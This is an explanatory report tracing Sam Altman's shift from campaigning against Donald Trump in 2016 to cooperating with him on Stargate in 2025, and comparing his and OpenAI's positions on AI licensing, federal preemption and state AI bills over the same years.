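# Sam Altman's turn from criticizing Donald Trump in 2016 to cooperating with him in 2025

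## What did Altman say about Trump in 2016 and in the years that followed?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. When Donald Trump ran for president in 2016, Altman was better known as president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gave very young companies $120,000 and three months of close coaching in return for 7 percent of their shares. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab less than a year old, and Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) listed him as OpenAI's co-chairman.

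Altman campaigned against Trump in 2016 and gave money to Trump's opponents for years afterwards. In January 2025 he joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to build AI data centers. That month he also wrote that watching the president more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him" (Fortune, 2025).

Judging whether Altman's views on AI policy changed at the same time requires three terms: licensing, federal preemption and voluntary commitments. Licensing means that a developer must get the government's permission before building or releasing certain AI models, much as a drug company must before selling a medicine. Federal preemption means that a national law or policy overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, with or without a national standard to replace them. Trump moved in that direction in December 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to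 challenge state AI laws deemed "burdensome," according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by companies that no law enforces. Trump's June 2026 order is also voluntary, since AI companies may hand over a model for up to 30 days of cybersecurity checks before release but do not have to.

### The June 2016 post

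Altman's first long statement on Trump was a June 2016 blog post, whose full text appears in Mic's *A Tech Luminary Nails Why You Should Speak Out Against Trump*. He opened with concessions, agreeing with Trump that many Americans "are getting screwed by the system" and that the economy was growing too slowly. He also agreed that the country was "drowning in political correctness" and that broken campaign finance laws had produced a class of ineffective career politicians. He wrote that Trump might even be right to doubt free trade, and that Trump's supporters "are not dumb."

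Altman thought Trump's remedies were wrong, many of them so wrong that he found them hard even to respond to, but he spent far longer on Trump's manner: "He is not merely irresponsible. He is irresponsible in the way dictators are." As evidence he cited Trump's complaint that a judge of Mexican descent was treating him unfairly because of that heritage, and his call to ban Muslims from entering the country. When supporters beat up a homeless Hispanic man and cited Trump, Trump called them "very passionate." He had also suggested that President Obama was somehow responsible for the mass shooting in Orlando that month.

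People usually shorten the next passage to "Altman compared Trump to Hitler," as Gizmodo already did in October 2016. Altman wrote that for anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s, it was "chilling to watch Trump in action," because hard economic times make it easy to stir up hatred of outsiders. He could not tell how much of this Trump believed and how much was calculation, but thought that by saying it, Trump signaled to other people that it was acceptable to believe. He described Trump's claim that he would make America great by keeping Americans safe from outsiders as a "Big Lie," a term he took from Hitler for a falsehood so large and so often repeated that people come to accept it.

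A few lines later, Altman wrote that Hillary Clinton also had a "dangerously bad Big Lie," which was that there was no big problem at all. So his comparison of Trump to Hitler was about propaganda and scapegoating. He warned that "demagogic hate-mongers lead down terrible paths," but he did not predict that Trump would do what Hitler did.

Altman also made an economic argument against Trump. He held that the country needed growth above all, because without it politics becomes zero-sum, and one group gains only what another loses. In his view, Trump had no serious plan for growth, and in particular none for "major investments in research and technology." Fear of outsiders, he argued, served to distract voters from the lack of a plan.

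Altman knew that the post might hurt Y Combinator. He wrote that business people could reasonably stay neutral in public during an ordinary election, but that this election was not ordinary. He called on Republicans who had endorsed Trump to start speaking up.

### The dispute over Peter Thiel

In October 2016, people in the tech industry began asking whether Altman's firm, Y Combinator, would drop Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor and PayPal co-founder who advised its startups as a part-time partner. *Silicon Valley Torn Over Investor Peter Thiel's Support of Donald Trump* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) traced the questions to a New York Times report that Thiel had put $1.25 million behind Trump.

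Altman answered on Monday 17 October with a numbered series of tweets and a blog post, *The 2016 Election*. In the post he endorsed Clinton, his first endorsement of a presidential candidate. He wrote that Trump was "a real threat to the safety of women, minorities, and immigrants," and that this alone more than disqualified him. He expected a Trump presidency to be a disaster for the economy, and thought Trump himself was "even more dangerous than his policies." On Twitter he called Trump unfit for office and a danger to national security. In another 2016 tweet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman now backs Donald Trump*, he called Trump's principles "an unacceptable threat to America." At the start of the year, his godson's father, who was born in Mexico and feared deportation, had persuaded him to work on the election. Altman had also helped found VotePlz, a project to register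 young voters.

Altman still kept Thiel. As far as he knew, firing someone for supporting a major party's nominee would be unprecedented, and he called it "a dangerous path to start down." He thought Trump had won the nomination partly because Americans had stopped talking to people unlike themselves, and that firing Trump's supporters would make that worse. Thiel's role was also small, since he had no vote in how the firm was run and took no equity. But Altman said Thiel would no longer be part of the firm if he said some of the things that Trump said.

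Ellen Pao, a former chief executive of Reddit, had co-founded Project Include, a group that worked to diversify the technology industry. According to The Intercept (2016), the group had invited Y Combinator into one of its programs to reach the firm's nearly 1,000 companies. Project Include now ended the relationship. Pao agreed that nobody should lose a job over political views, but Motherboard quoted her as saying, "this isn't a disagreement on tax policy, this is advocating hatred and violence."

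In *Shame on Y Combinator* (2016), the programmer Marco Arment criticized the limit itself, arguing that giving Trump more than a million dollars amounts to general support for what Trump had said and done. If repeating Trump's words would end Thiel's role, he argued, paying for the campaign that spread them should end it too. Gizmodo pointed out that an ordinary voter who endorsed the Muslim ban aloud would be unfit for Y Combinator, while a billionaire who financed the candidate could stay. It also listed steps short of firing that Altman had not taken, such as asking Thiel to resign, and noted that the two were close friends.

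Altman partly answered this in the October post, where he wrote that he did not ascribe every position of a politician to that politician's supporters. Arment's argument works only if donating to a candidate also means endorsing the candidate's statements. But Altman also wrote that he did not understand how anyone could go on backing a man who "brags about sexual assault," and he never explained why speech should matter so much more than money. On Twitter he said that he understood the people who cut ties, though he disagreed with them, and that he might be wrong, "particularly in this case." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended him in *May reason trump the Trump in all of us* as a decent person whom others were shaming unfairly.

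BuzzFeed News' *Y Combinator Cuts Ties With Peter Thiel After Ending Part-Time Partner Program* reported in November 2017 that Thiel's role had ended when the firm closed the program. Some of the other part-time partners moved to a new group of advisers, but Thiel did not. Altman declined to comment, and the report does not link Thiel's departure to Trump.

On election night, as the count turned toward Trump, Altman wrote "i'd like to wake up now please." He then wrote that he had never felt so alone in a room full of people. *Silicon Valley Is Panicking About a Donald Trump Presidency* (Hackett, 2016) collected both posts along with similar ones from other technology executives.

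### Trump's first months in office

A week into his first term, Trump signed an order barring entry to people from several mainly Muslim countries. Altman responded the next day with *Time to Take a Stand*. He called the order "tantamount to a Muslim ban" and objected that it also canceled visas and green cards already issued, which he saw as breaking the country's contract with every immigrant. He wanted chief executives to speak out together early that week, so that no company bore the risk alone, and he told employees to push them, since technology companies work hard to keep their staff.

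The post also contains advice that bears on Altman's later conduct. He urged readers who thought the order had not crossed a line to decide now what would, by thinking of an action that Trump might take "and write it down." He reasoned that gradual escalation shifts people's sense of what is acceptable, so a standard set in advance is harder to bend than one worked out along the way. The order had evidently crossed Altman's own line already, and he named no future act that would rule out working with Trump.

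Altman also warned "anyone involved in this administration" that they would spend the rest of their lives having to account for their complicity. He aimed this warning at officials and the politicians around them. He did not extend it to companies that did business with the government, though he told those companies that silence would encourage more of the same.

Altman asked readers not to demonize Trump's voters, whose help he thought Trump's opponents would eventually need. In early 2017 he talked to 100 of these voters, some in person around the country and some online. Almost none would let him use their names, and one, in Silicon Valley, asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement first. He cautioned in *What I Heard From Trump Supporters* that these conversations were not a poll.

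Altman summarized the interviews at the top with one voter's advice that the left could beat Trump next time, "but not if you keep mocking us." At least a third of the conversations turned to Trump's refusal to be politically correct. Opposition to abortion came up often, and so did immigration. Altman was most surprised that economic worries seemed to have very little to do with people's views on immigration. They talked instead about safety, community and "losing our culture." Those answers are hard to reconcile with his own argument in June 2016 that a weak economy left voters open to hatred of outsiders. Many interviewees disliked things about Trump, including how he talked about women. Altman was still looking for ways to defeat Trump and asked each person what would change their vote. Several said that a war or proof of the Russia allegations would turn them against him.

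Altman's tone softened a little in a 2017 talk in San Francisco, summarized in Axios' *What Y Combinator chief thinks of Trump, AI and startups* (2017). He said Trump was right that many Americans had been left behind, and he partly blamed the technology industry. He also said people should "root for" the president's success and try to change his mind. He was glad that Elon Musk, his co-chairman at OpenAI, sat on Trump's council of chief executives, but of joining it he said, "I don't think I could stomach it myself." That spring, in *Tech Workers' Values*, Altman, Cleaver and Krisiloff invited technology workers to a meeting on how they could use their influence to make employers protect privacy and the rule of law.

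In his 2016 and 2017 posts, Altman mostly criticized Trump's character, citing his rages, casual racism and contempt for the Constitution. His policy complaints concerned growth, research spending and immigration, and a president could address the one about research by spending money on it. He did not criticize Trump over AI regulation in any of these posts, although he had already argued for regulating AI in his 2015 *Machine Intelligence* blog posts. The closest he came was a 2017 post on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all services alike. He opposed the Federal Communications Commission's plan to loosen its net neutrality rules but did not mention Trump.

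### Donations and remarks up to the 2024 election

Altman donated overwhelmingly to Democrats. The Daily Dot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman only donated to two senators in 2023* found one federal gift to a Republican candidate in the years it covered, $2,700 to Representative Patrick McHenry in 2018. Altman gave the most in 2020, more than $700,000, mostly to Joe Biden's fundraising committee and two super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). He began supporting Biden less than a month before the election, after backing five of Biden's rivals for the nomination.

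The following year he thanked Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, for working against Trump's re-election, and said that without Hoffman "Trump would still be in office." Invezz (2025) dates the remark to both 2020 and 2021, but it makes sense only after Trump left the White House in January 2021. The Advocate quotes similar old tweets, including "Back to work tomorrow on a new project to stop Trump."

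Altman made about $224,000 in federal political donations in 2022 and just under $300,000 in 2023. Most of the 2023 total went to the Biden Victory Fund in two transfers of $100,000, both dated 14 June, according to a Federal Election Commission filing described in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has donated $200,000 to Biden campaign*.

In July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Trump, Altman urged Americans to "turn down the rhetoric," as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO tells Americans to 'turn down the rhetoric'*. The statement did not endorse Trump. The first sign of a change in Altman's political giving came in October, before the election. According to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025), he gave the legal maximum of $3,300 to each of two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Sixteen months earlier, he had given Biden's fund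 about thirty times the combined amount.

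## How did Altman come to cooperate with Trump by January 2025, and why?

Altman started working his way into Trump's circle before the November 2024 election, according to Kang and Metz's *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, which is based on interviews with more than a dozen people who knew about the effort. They report that he relied on three Trump allies: Doug Burgum, the governor of North Dakota and later Trump's nominee for interior secretary; Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle; and Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The effort went on for months, but Kang and Metz do not say when it began. Altman's October gifts to two Republican senators fit the same period.

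### From the election to the inauguration

Altman congratulated Trump on X on 6 November, the day after the vote. *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he also called it "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead in "developing AI with democratic values." In a Fox Business interview on 1 December, seven weeks before Trump took office, Altman said that AI differs from other software because it takes massive amounts of power, computer chips and data centers, and that the United States had to build these at home if it wanted to lead. "I believe President-elect Trump will be very good at that," he said. In 2016 he had complained that Trump had no serious plan for investing in technology, so he had reversed himself on this point.

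On 13 December an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Altman would give $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which is privately financed and pays for the events around a president's swearing-in. Altman said in a statement that Trump "will lead our country into the age of AI" and that he was eager to support Trump, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund*.

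Altman gave the $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee from his own money, not OpenAI's. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) lists Samuel Harris Altman, an individual, as the donor and 13 December, the day the gift was announced, as the date of receipt. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024) attributed the gift to OpenAI, but the article itself called it personal. The gift was larger than his total federal political donations in 2020, his biggest year as a Democratic donor, but it made up only about 0.4 percent of the $240 million the committee kept after refunds. Trump's first inauguration had raised $107 million, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025).

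Altman gave a fuller reason for working with Trump in a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January. He expected the industry to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, "during this president's term," and said that "getting that right seems really important." He thought it should "transcend any political issues," and his reasoning would have applied equally if Kamala Harris had won the election. Hetzner (2025), in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power*, interpreted Altman's remarks as a case for gaining initial access to the administration.

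On 17 January, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet wrote to Altman and several other donors. They suspected the technology industry of giving to "avoid scrutiny, limit regulation, and buy favor." In the letters, which Senator Warren's office (2025) published, they pointed out that OpenAI faced two open federal investigations. The Federal Trade Commission was looking into harm to consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission into whether the company had misled investors. The senators asked when and why the company had decided to give, who had decided, and whether the board and shareholders knew. They also asked about any conversations with Trump's transition team about the gift.

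Altman posted the letter on X with the comment "funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats." The Hill's *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation* reported that he called it a personal contribution and said the questions confused him, since "my company did not make a decision." He was right that most of the questions rested on a wrong premise. But his post did not address why he gave the money or whether he had discussed it with the transition team, which are relevant to a personal donation too. In Axios' *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025), a company spokesperson did give a reason, saying that Altman believed Trump would lead the country at "a pivotal moment for AI" and looked forward to working with him.

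### The Stargate announcement

Days before the inauguration, Altman and Trump spoke by phone for 25 minutes. Three people familiar with the call told Kang and Metz that Altman predicted AGI would arrive during Trump's term. He also said OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers, which would help the United States develop AGI before China. The partners had been working on the project for months, and they timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it in his first days in office.

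At the inauguration on 20 January, Altman watched from an overflow room while Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had places near Trump. The next day he stood behind Trump at the White House with Ellison and Son. Trump introduced Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" in AI infrastructure and create more than 100,000 jobs almost immediately.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes the plan more cautiously, stating that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI of operations, with Son as chairman. Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners.

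The $500 billion was a goal, and it is unclear how firm even the first $100 billion was. Altman had reportedly told Trump that the deal was complete. Son said at the White House that the partners had signed only the day before, but OpenAI wrote that they were still finalizing "definitive agreements." All of the money was to be private, as RTÉ's *Trump announces private-sector $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure* reported.

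The government's role was to speed up construction. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Trump said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations" and make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites. Data centers on this scale need as much power as a city, and a developer that can build its own power plant does not have to wait for the grid to supply it.

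In brief remarks, Altman said he was thrilled to be building in the United States and told Trump, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President." Son said the partners would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost. Ellison also said the project would be impossible without Trump, and a few sentences later he said the first data centers were already under construction in Texas. Ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up in Abilene.

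Work at Abilene had therefore begun before Trump took office, and the name "Stargate" was older still. RTÉ recalled a March 2024 report in The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data center project, including a supercomputer called "Stargate," for 2028. It was unclear whether the White House plan was an update of that one. Just Security noted that President Biden, a week before leaving office, had also ordered agencies to lease federal land for very large AI data centers and clean power plants. In thanking Trump, Altman gave him more credit than the project's history supports, although Trump may well have made the later sites easier to build.

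Construction has continued since. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that in November 2026 Texas issued a permit for a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant to power Stargate Frontier, a campus where building was "well underway." Four months earlier, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) had described the project as facing serious risks and its organizers as still having to prove they could turn a $500 billion plan into working infrastructure.

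### The "npc trap" post

Musk attacked Stargate on X almost at once, writing that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured." Other people also had doubts because SoftBank held only about $30 billion in cash, according to *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump* (Nolan, 2025). Altman told Musk that he was "wrong, as you surely know," and invited him to visit the Texas site. He added that what was great for the country was not always best for Musk's companies, and that he hoped Musk would mostly put America first in his new role. Musk replied by bringing up Altman's old anti-Trump tweets.

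In the middle of this quarrel, on 22 January, Altman wrote that watching Trump more carefully had changed his perspective. He wished he had done more of his own thinking and said he "definitely fell in the npc trap." An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game character that the player does not control, and as an insult the term means someone who repeats the crowd's opinions as if following a script. Altman now thought Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways," though he wrote, "I'm not going to agree with him on everything."

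Altman named no action or policy of Trump's that had changed his mind, as The Advocate's *Sam Altman, the gay OpenAI CEO who once called Trump 'terrible'* also noted, and he did not take back any particular charge from 2016. His description of his earlier self is also odd, because he had plainly done some thinking of his own, whether or not he was wrong about Trump. In 2016 he conceded several points to Trump before criticizing him at length, and in 2017 he interviewed 100 Trump voters to find out what he was missing.

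### Explanations for the turn

OpenAI's need for data centers explains more of Altman's conduct than anything else. Data centers were the subject of the December interview, the phone call and the White House event, and Altman's first praise for Trump was about them too. A president can speed up permits and power plants, and can lend a project prestige, which matters to a company raising money on this scale. Oracle's shares rose 7 percent on the first reports of Stargate. But the capital came from private investors, and OpenAI would have needed a working relationship with any president. Biden's order on federal land suggests that a Democratic administration would have been willing to help. The need for infrastructure gave Altman a good reason to cooperate with Trump, but it did not require him to announce that he had misjudged Trump.

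Altman's own explanation covers that announcement. People do change their minds about someone after dealing with him directly, and the admission was somewhat embarrassing for Altman. But he wrote that he had watched Trump more carefully "recently," while by Kang and Metz's account he was already seeking Trump's favor before the election. He might have approached Trump for business reasons and come to like him afterwards. Altman didn't name an act or policy that changed his mind, so outsiders can't check his explanation.

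Musk gave Altman a more urgent reason to reach Trump personally. The two men had founded OpenAI with others in 2015, and Musk left its board in early 2018. By late 2024, Musk ran a competing AI company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding purpose. He had also asked a federal judge to stop it from becoming more fully for-profit. Musk had spent more than $250 million on Trump's campaign, and Trump had put him in charge of an effort to cut federal spending and regulation. OpenAI was under two federal investigations and had reason to fear a hostile adviser in the White House.

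At a New York Times conference on 4 December, Altman said he was "not that worried" about Musk's influence, though he "may turn out to be wrong," according to Fortune (2024). A month later he told Bloomberg that he did not think Musk would use political power against a competitor. These statements are weak evidence that Altman did not fear Musk, because an executive who did would have had little to gain by saying so. Kang and Metz describe the Stargate announcement as a way of outflanking Musk.

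The threat from Musk explains the private call and the careful timing better than it explains Altman's later conduct. When Musk and Trump fell out in mid-2025, Altman told reporters that "Elon busts up with everybody" (Fortune, 2025), but he did not back away from Trump. The Daily Beast's *How Elon Musk’s Nemesis Outplayed Him*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes him as trying to take Musk's place as the president's closest ally in technology. If Altman had wanted only protection, he could have kept more distance from Trump after the falling-out.

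Several technology companies and executives gave to Trump's inauguration, so Altman's gift needs no explanation specific to him. Meta announced a $1 million donation the day before he did, and Amazon, which had given $58,000 to Trump's first inauguration, also promised $1 million. Google and Microsoft followed, as did Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who, like Altman, gave personally. The inaugural committee's filing also lists $50,000 from Anthropic, a rival AI company. In Michigan Public's *Tech moguls Altman, Bezos and Zuckerberg donate to Trump's inauguration fund*, the historian Margaret O'Mara said that executives saw "not much to be gained in outspoken opposition" and perhaps something to gain from open support. She thought they mainly wanted to escape regulation. Her explanation fits the industry's donations well, but Altman went further than most of the other donors. He launched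 a $500 billion project with Trump the day after the inauguration and apologized for his earlier opinion of him.

Altman had also become unhappy with the Democrats. In February 2025 he called the new administration a "breath of fresh air" and criticized Biden's as unfriendly to technology and business, according to *Sam Altman credits Trump for ‘vibe shift’ in Silicon Valley* (Nolan, 2025). On 4 July, in an X post quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that he had believed in "techno-capitalism" since he was 20. He said the Democratic Party had seemed reasonably close to that view then, but was "losing the plot when I was 30" and had since moved somewhere else entirely, leaving him "politically homeless." Lutz (2025) treated the post as a sign of Silicon Valley's wider move to the right.

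If the Democrats were already losing the plot when Altman turned 30 in 2015, he still gave them large sums for another eight years, presumably because he thought Trump was worse. His disappointment with the party can explain why he stopped giving so freely, but not why he stopped thinking Trump was worse. He also had not left the Democrats altogether. Within months of the inauguration, he was preparing to host a fundraiser for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. The Information reported that it would be his first such event for a Democrat since 2022, and called him "a canny opportunist" who knew how quickly power changes hands in Washington. The fundraiser is also consistent with his claim to belong to neither party.

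## Did his positions on AI regulation change at the same time?

Altman was asking governments to regulate AI before OpenAI existed and more than a year before his first long post about Trump. Separating his own statements from OpenAI's filings makes it easier to tell whether his position changed along with his politics, since other executives signed the company's letters.

### Before the turn, 2015 to 2024

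Altman made his first detailed proposal for regulating AI in March 2015, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported that week. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wanted the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, which he thought was probably decades away. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how. Past a certain point, governments could require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, submit parts of their code to outside review, and have a human step in before each new round of software self-improvement. He thought the job needed a new agency, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community."

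Altman believed that technology was often over-regulated, and he wanted rules with "minimal drag on innovation." But he dismissed the objection that regulation would let another country develop advanced AI first. He wrote that American companies had such a head start that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome it. Ten years later he was much more worried about losing that lead.

On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks of powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the federal government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Developers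 would have to test their models inside and outside the company before release and publish the results. He also wanted governments to consider applying licensing worldwide.

The written text left open the weaker option of registration, which only requires a developer to tell the government about a model. Altman went further in the hearing and proposed a new agency that could "take that license away," as quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who supported a federal AI agency included the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

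Altman never proposed licensing every AI model. In a 2023 OpenAI post on superintelligence, quoted by the blog Jabberwocking, he and his colleagues said companies should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. The blog called the plan "pie in the sky" because it would regulate only systems perhaps 20 years off. If so, Altman was offering to accept rules that would not affect OpenAI for a long time. In his written Senate testimony, he did not say where the threshold would lie. At the hearing, though, he suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, and such models could arrive well before superintelligence.

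OpenAI was less supportive when legislatures wrote binding rules. It lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act, according to Platformer's April 2026 column *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The column does not say when OpenAI lobbied or which provisions it wanted to weaken. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so lobbying over its original text would have come before Altman's turn toward Trump.

OpenAI's position is much better documented on SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols against critical harms, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The state's attorney general and a new state board would have enforced them. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed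 the letter.

Kwon argued that the federal government should handle national security because it has the expertise, and that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists. He wanted "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws." He would leave narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

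Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill," as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His description is close to fair. Kwon discussed the safety protocols and the state board, but he objected mainly to a state being in charge of them, and he said OpenAI supported the bill's aim of safe development. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

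Nothing in the letter suggests an appeal to Trump. Kwon praised President Biden's executive order on AI and cited Democratic opponents of the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter Lofgren had sent Wiener on 7 August.

### The March 2025 submission

OpenAI filed its first long policy statement under Trump on 13 March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, opened the 15-page filing with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders and titled its first chapter "Preemption." He complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures. He proposed that AI companies share their models and knowledge with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for protection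 from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. He cited SB 1047 as his example of such a rule, and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state laws.

Lehane was blunter in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). He said part of the incentive for companies should be that "you don’t have to go through the state stuff," which he expected to be much worse than anything federal.

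In August 2024 OpenAI had asked one state to leave frontier safety to federal rules. By 2025 it wanted the federal government to set state rules aside, but it proposed no binding federal rules to replace them. The Verge Today (2025) noted that the proposal contained no national framework and quoted Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research center, as saying that it "confuses me a little bit." Ball was unlikely to favor state regulation, so his confusion is more telling than a safety campaigner's would be. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) predicted that the request would start the year's most important debate on AI policy.

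The filing also asked for help with two other matters of great commercial value, one of which was copyright. OpenAI wanted the government to preserve the ability of American models to learn from copyrighted works under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones did not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." OpenAI was defending itself against copyright suits at the time.

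OpenAI wanted to keep a Biden export rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips. It asked to move more countries into the top tier and to drop the caps on how much computing power a country could buy, while still excluding China. A larger top tier would also have expanded the market for American AI.

OpenAI (2025) said the filing built on an Economic Blueprint it had released in January, so the company had worked out much of this program by the month Trump took office.

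### The May 2025 testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, was one of the two Republicans Altman had given money to the previous October. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. He added that the United States would lose influence if rules kept its companies from getting data, building infrastructure or making the products people want.

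| | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | A federal license or registration for models above a capability threshold | A heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Government helps experts develop and update them; licensed developers must comply | Industry works them out first; a government body may then adopt them |
| Level of government | Federal, with international coordination | One "light touch" federal framework, not 50 state ones |
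| What the administration wanted | Biden: protection against risks while keeping the US lead | Trump: removal of "barriers" to AI innovation |

Cruz asked a leading question, using the word "heavy-handed" and a comparison with Europe. Altman could have opposed such a system while still favoring a license for the few most powerful models, which he had asked for two years earlier, but he did not make that exception. Fortune (2025) called the new testimony "worlds away" from the old.

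His other answers were milder. When the Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that the more he learned about how the world works, the more he feared that policy could go too far. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and he called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

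Senators' positions had also changed. In 2023, senators of both parties had backed a licensing agency, but Schatz later said he knew of nobody on the Democratic side who was proposing European-style approval before release. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also warned the committee against pre-approval requirements. The commentary in thezvi speculates that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes."

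### State laws after the hearing

Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad," because he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. He said a single, light federal framework seemed "important and fine."

Republicans in Congress soon proposed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025. Altman's answer to Lummis supports the aim of such a ban, but he did not endorse ten years with neither state nor federal rules. He wanted a federal framework to replace state laws, and the ban would have blocked state laws without creating a federal one.

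With the bar gone, OpenAI turned back to California. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 12 August, it asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, as OpenAI had (OpenAI, 2025). It also wanted smaller developers exempted from duplicate state rules. The request was more modest than preemption, because California could still have applied its own rules to a frontier developer that had made neither commitment.

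It is unclear how OpenAI responded to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The order gave the company less than it had asked for in March, since by OpenAI's account only an act of Congress could override state laws. Agencies can sue or pressure a state, but its law stays in force unless a court blocks it or the legislature repeals or changes it.

### OpenAI's defense and the critics' answer

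In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it had "consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines, citing Altman's testimony and its earlier submissions to Newsom. The claim is accurate on the choice between federal and state rules. Altman asked for federal licensing in 2023, Kwon wanted federal rules in 2024, and Lehane wanted the federal government to override the states in 2025.

But the defense leaves out what the federal rules would require. In 2023 Altman wanted to require developers to get a license. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted participation to be voluntary, with legal protection for companies that took part. Both policies are national, but only the first would let the government stop a release.

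Platformer argues that OpenAI has fought legislatures "at every turn" when they tried to regulate AI. Besides SB 1047 and the EU Act, the column cites SB 53, a California transparency bill. OpenAI sent a sheriff with a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate for the bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits. The column also cites an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026. It would have shielded developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

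The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. His phrase "at every turn" is too strong, because OpenAI signed the EU code and in 2024 endorsed a bill in Congress to strengthen the US AI Safety Institute. But the federal bills Kwon listed in his letter would have supported that institute, research and education, and as he described them, none would have forced a developer to make a model safer. The Illinois bill also complicates OpenAI's defense, because a company that objects to state rules on principle should be wary of a state liability shield too.

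### Three explanations

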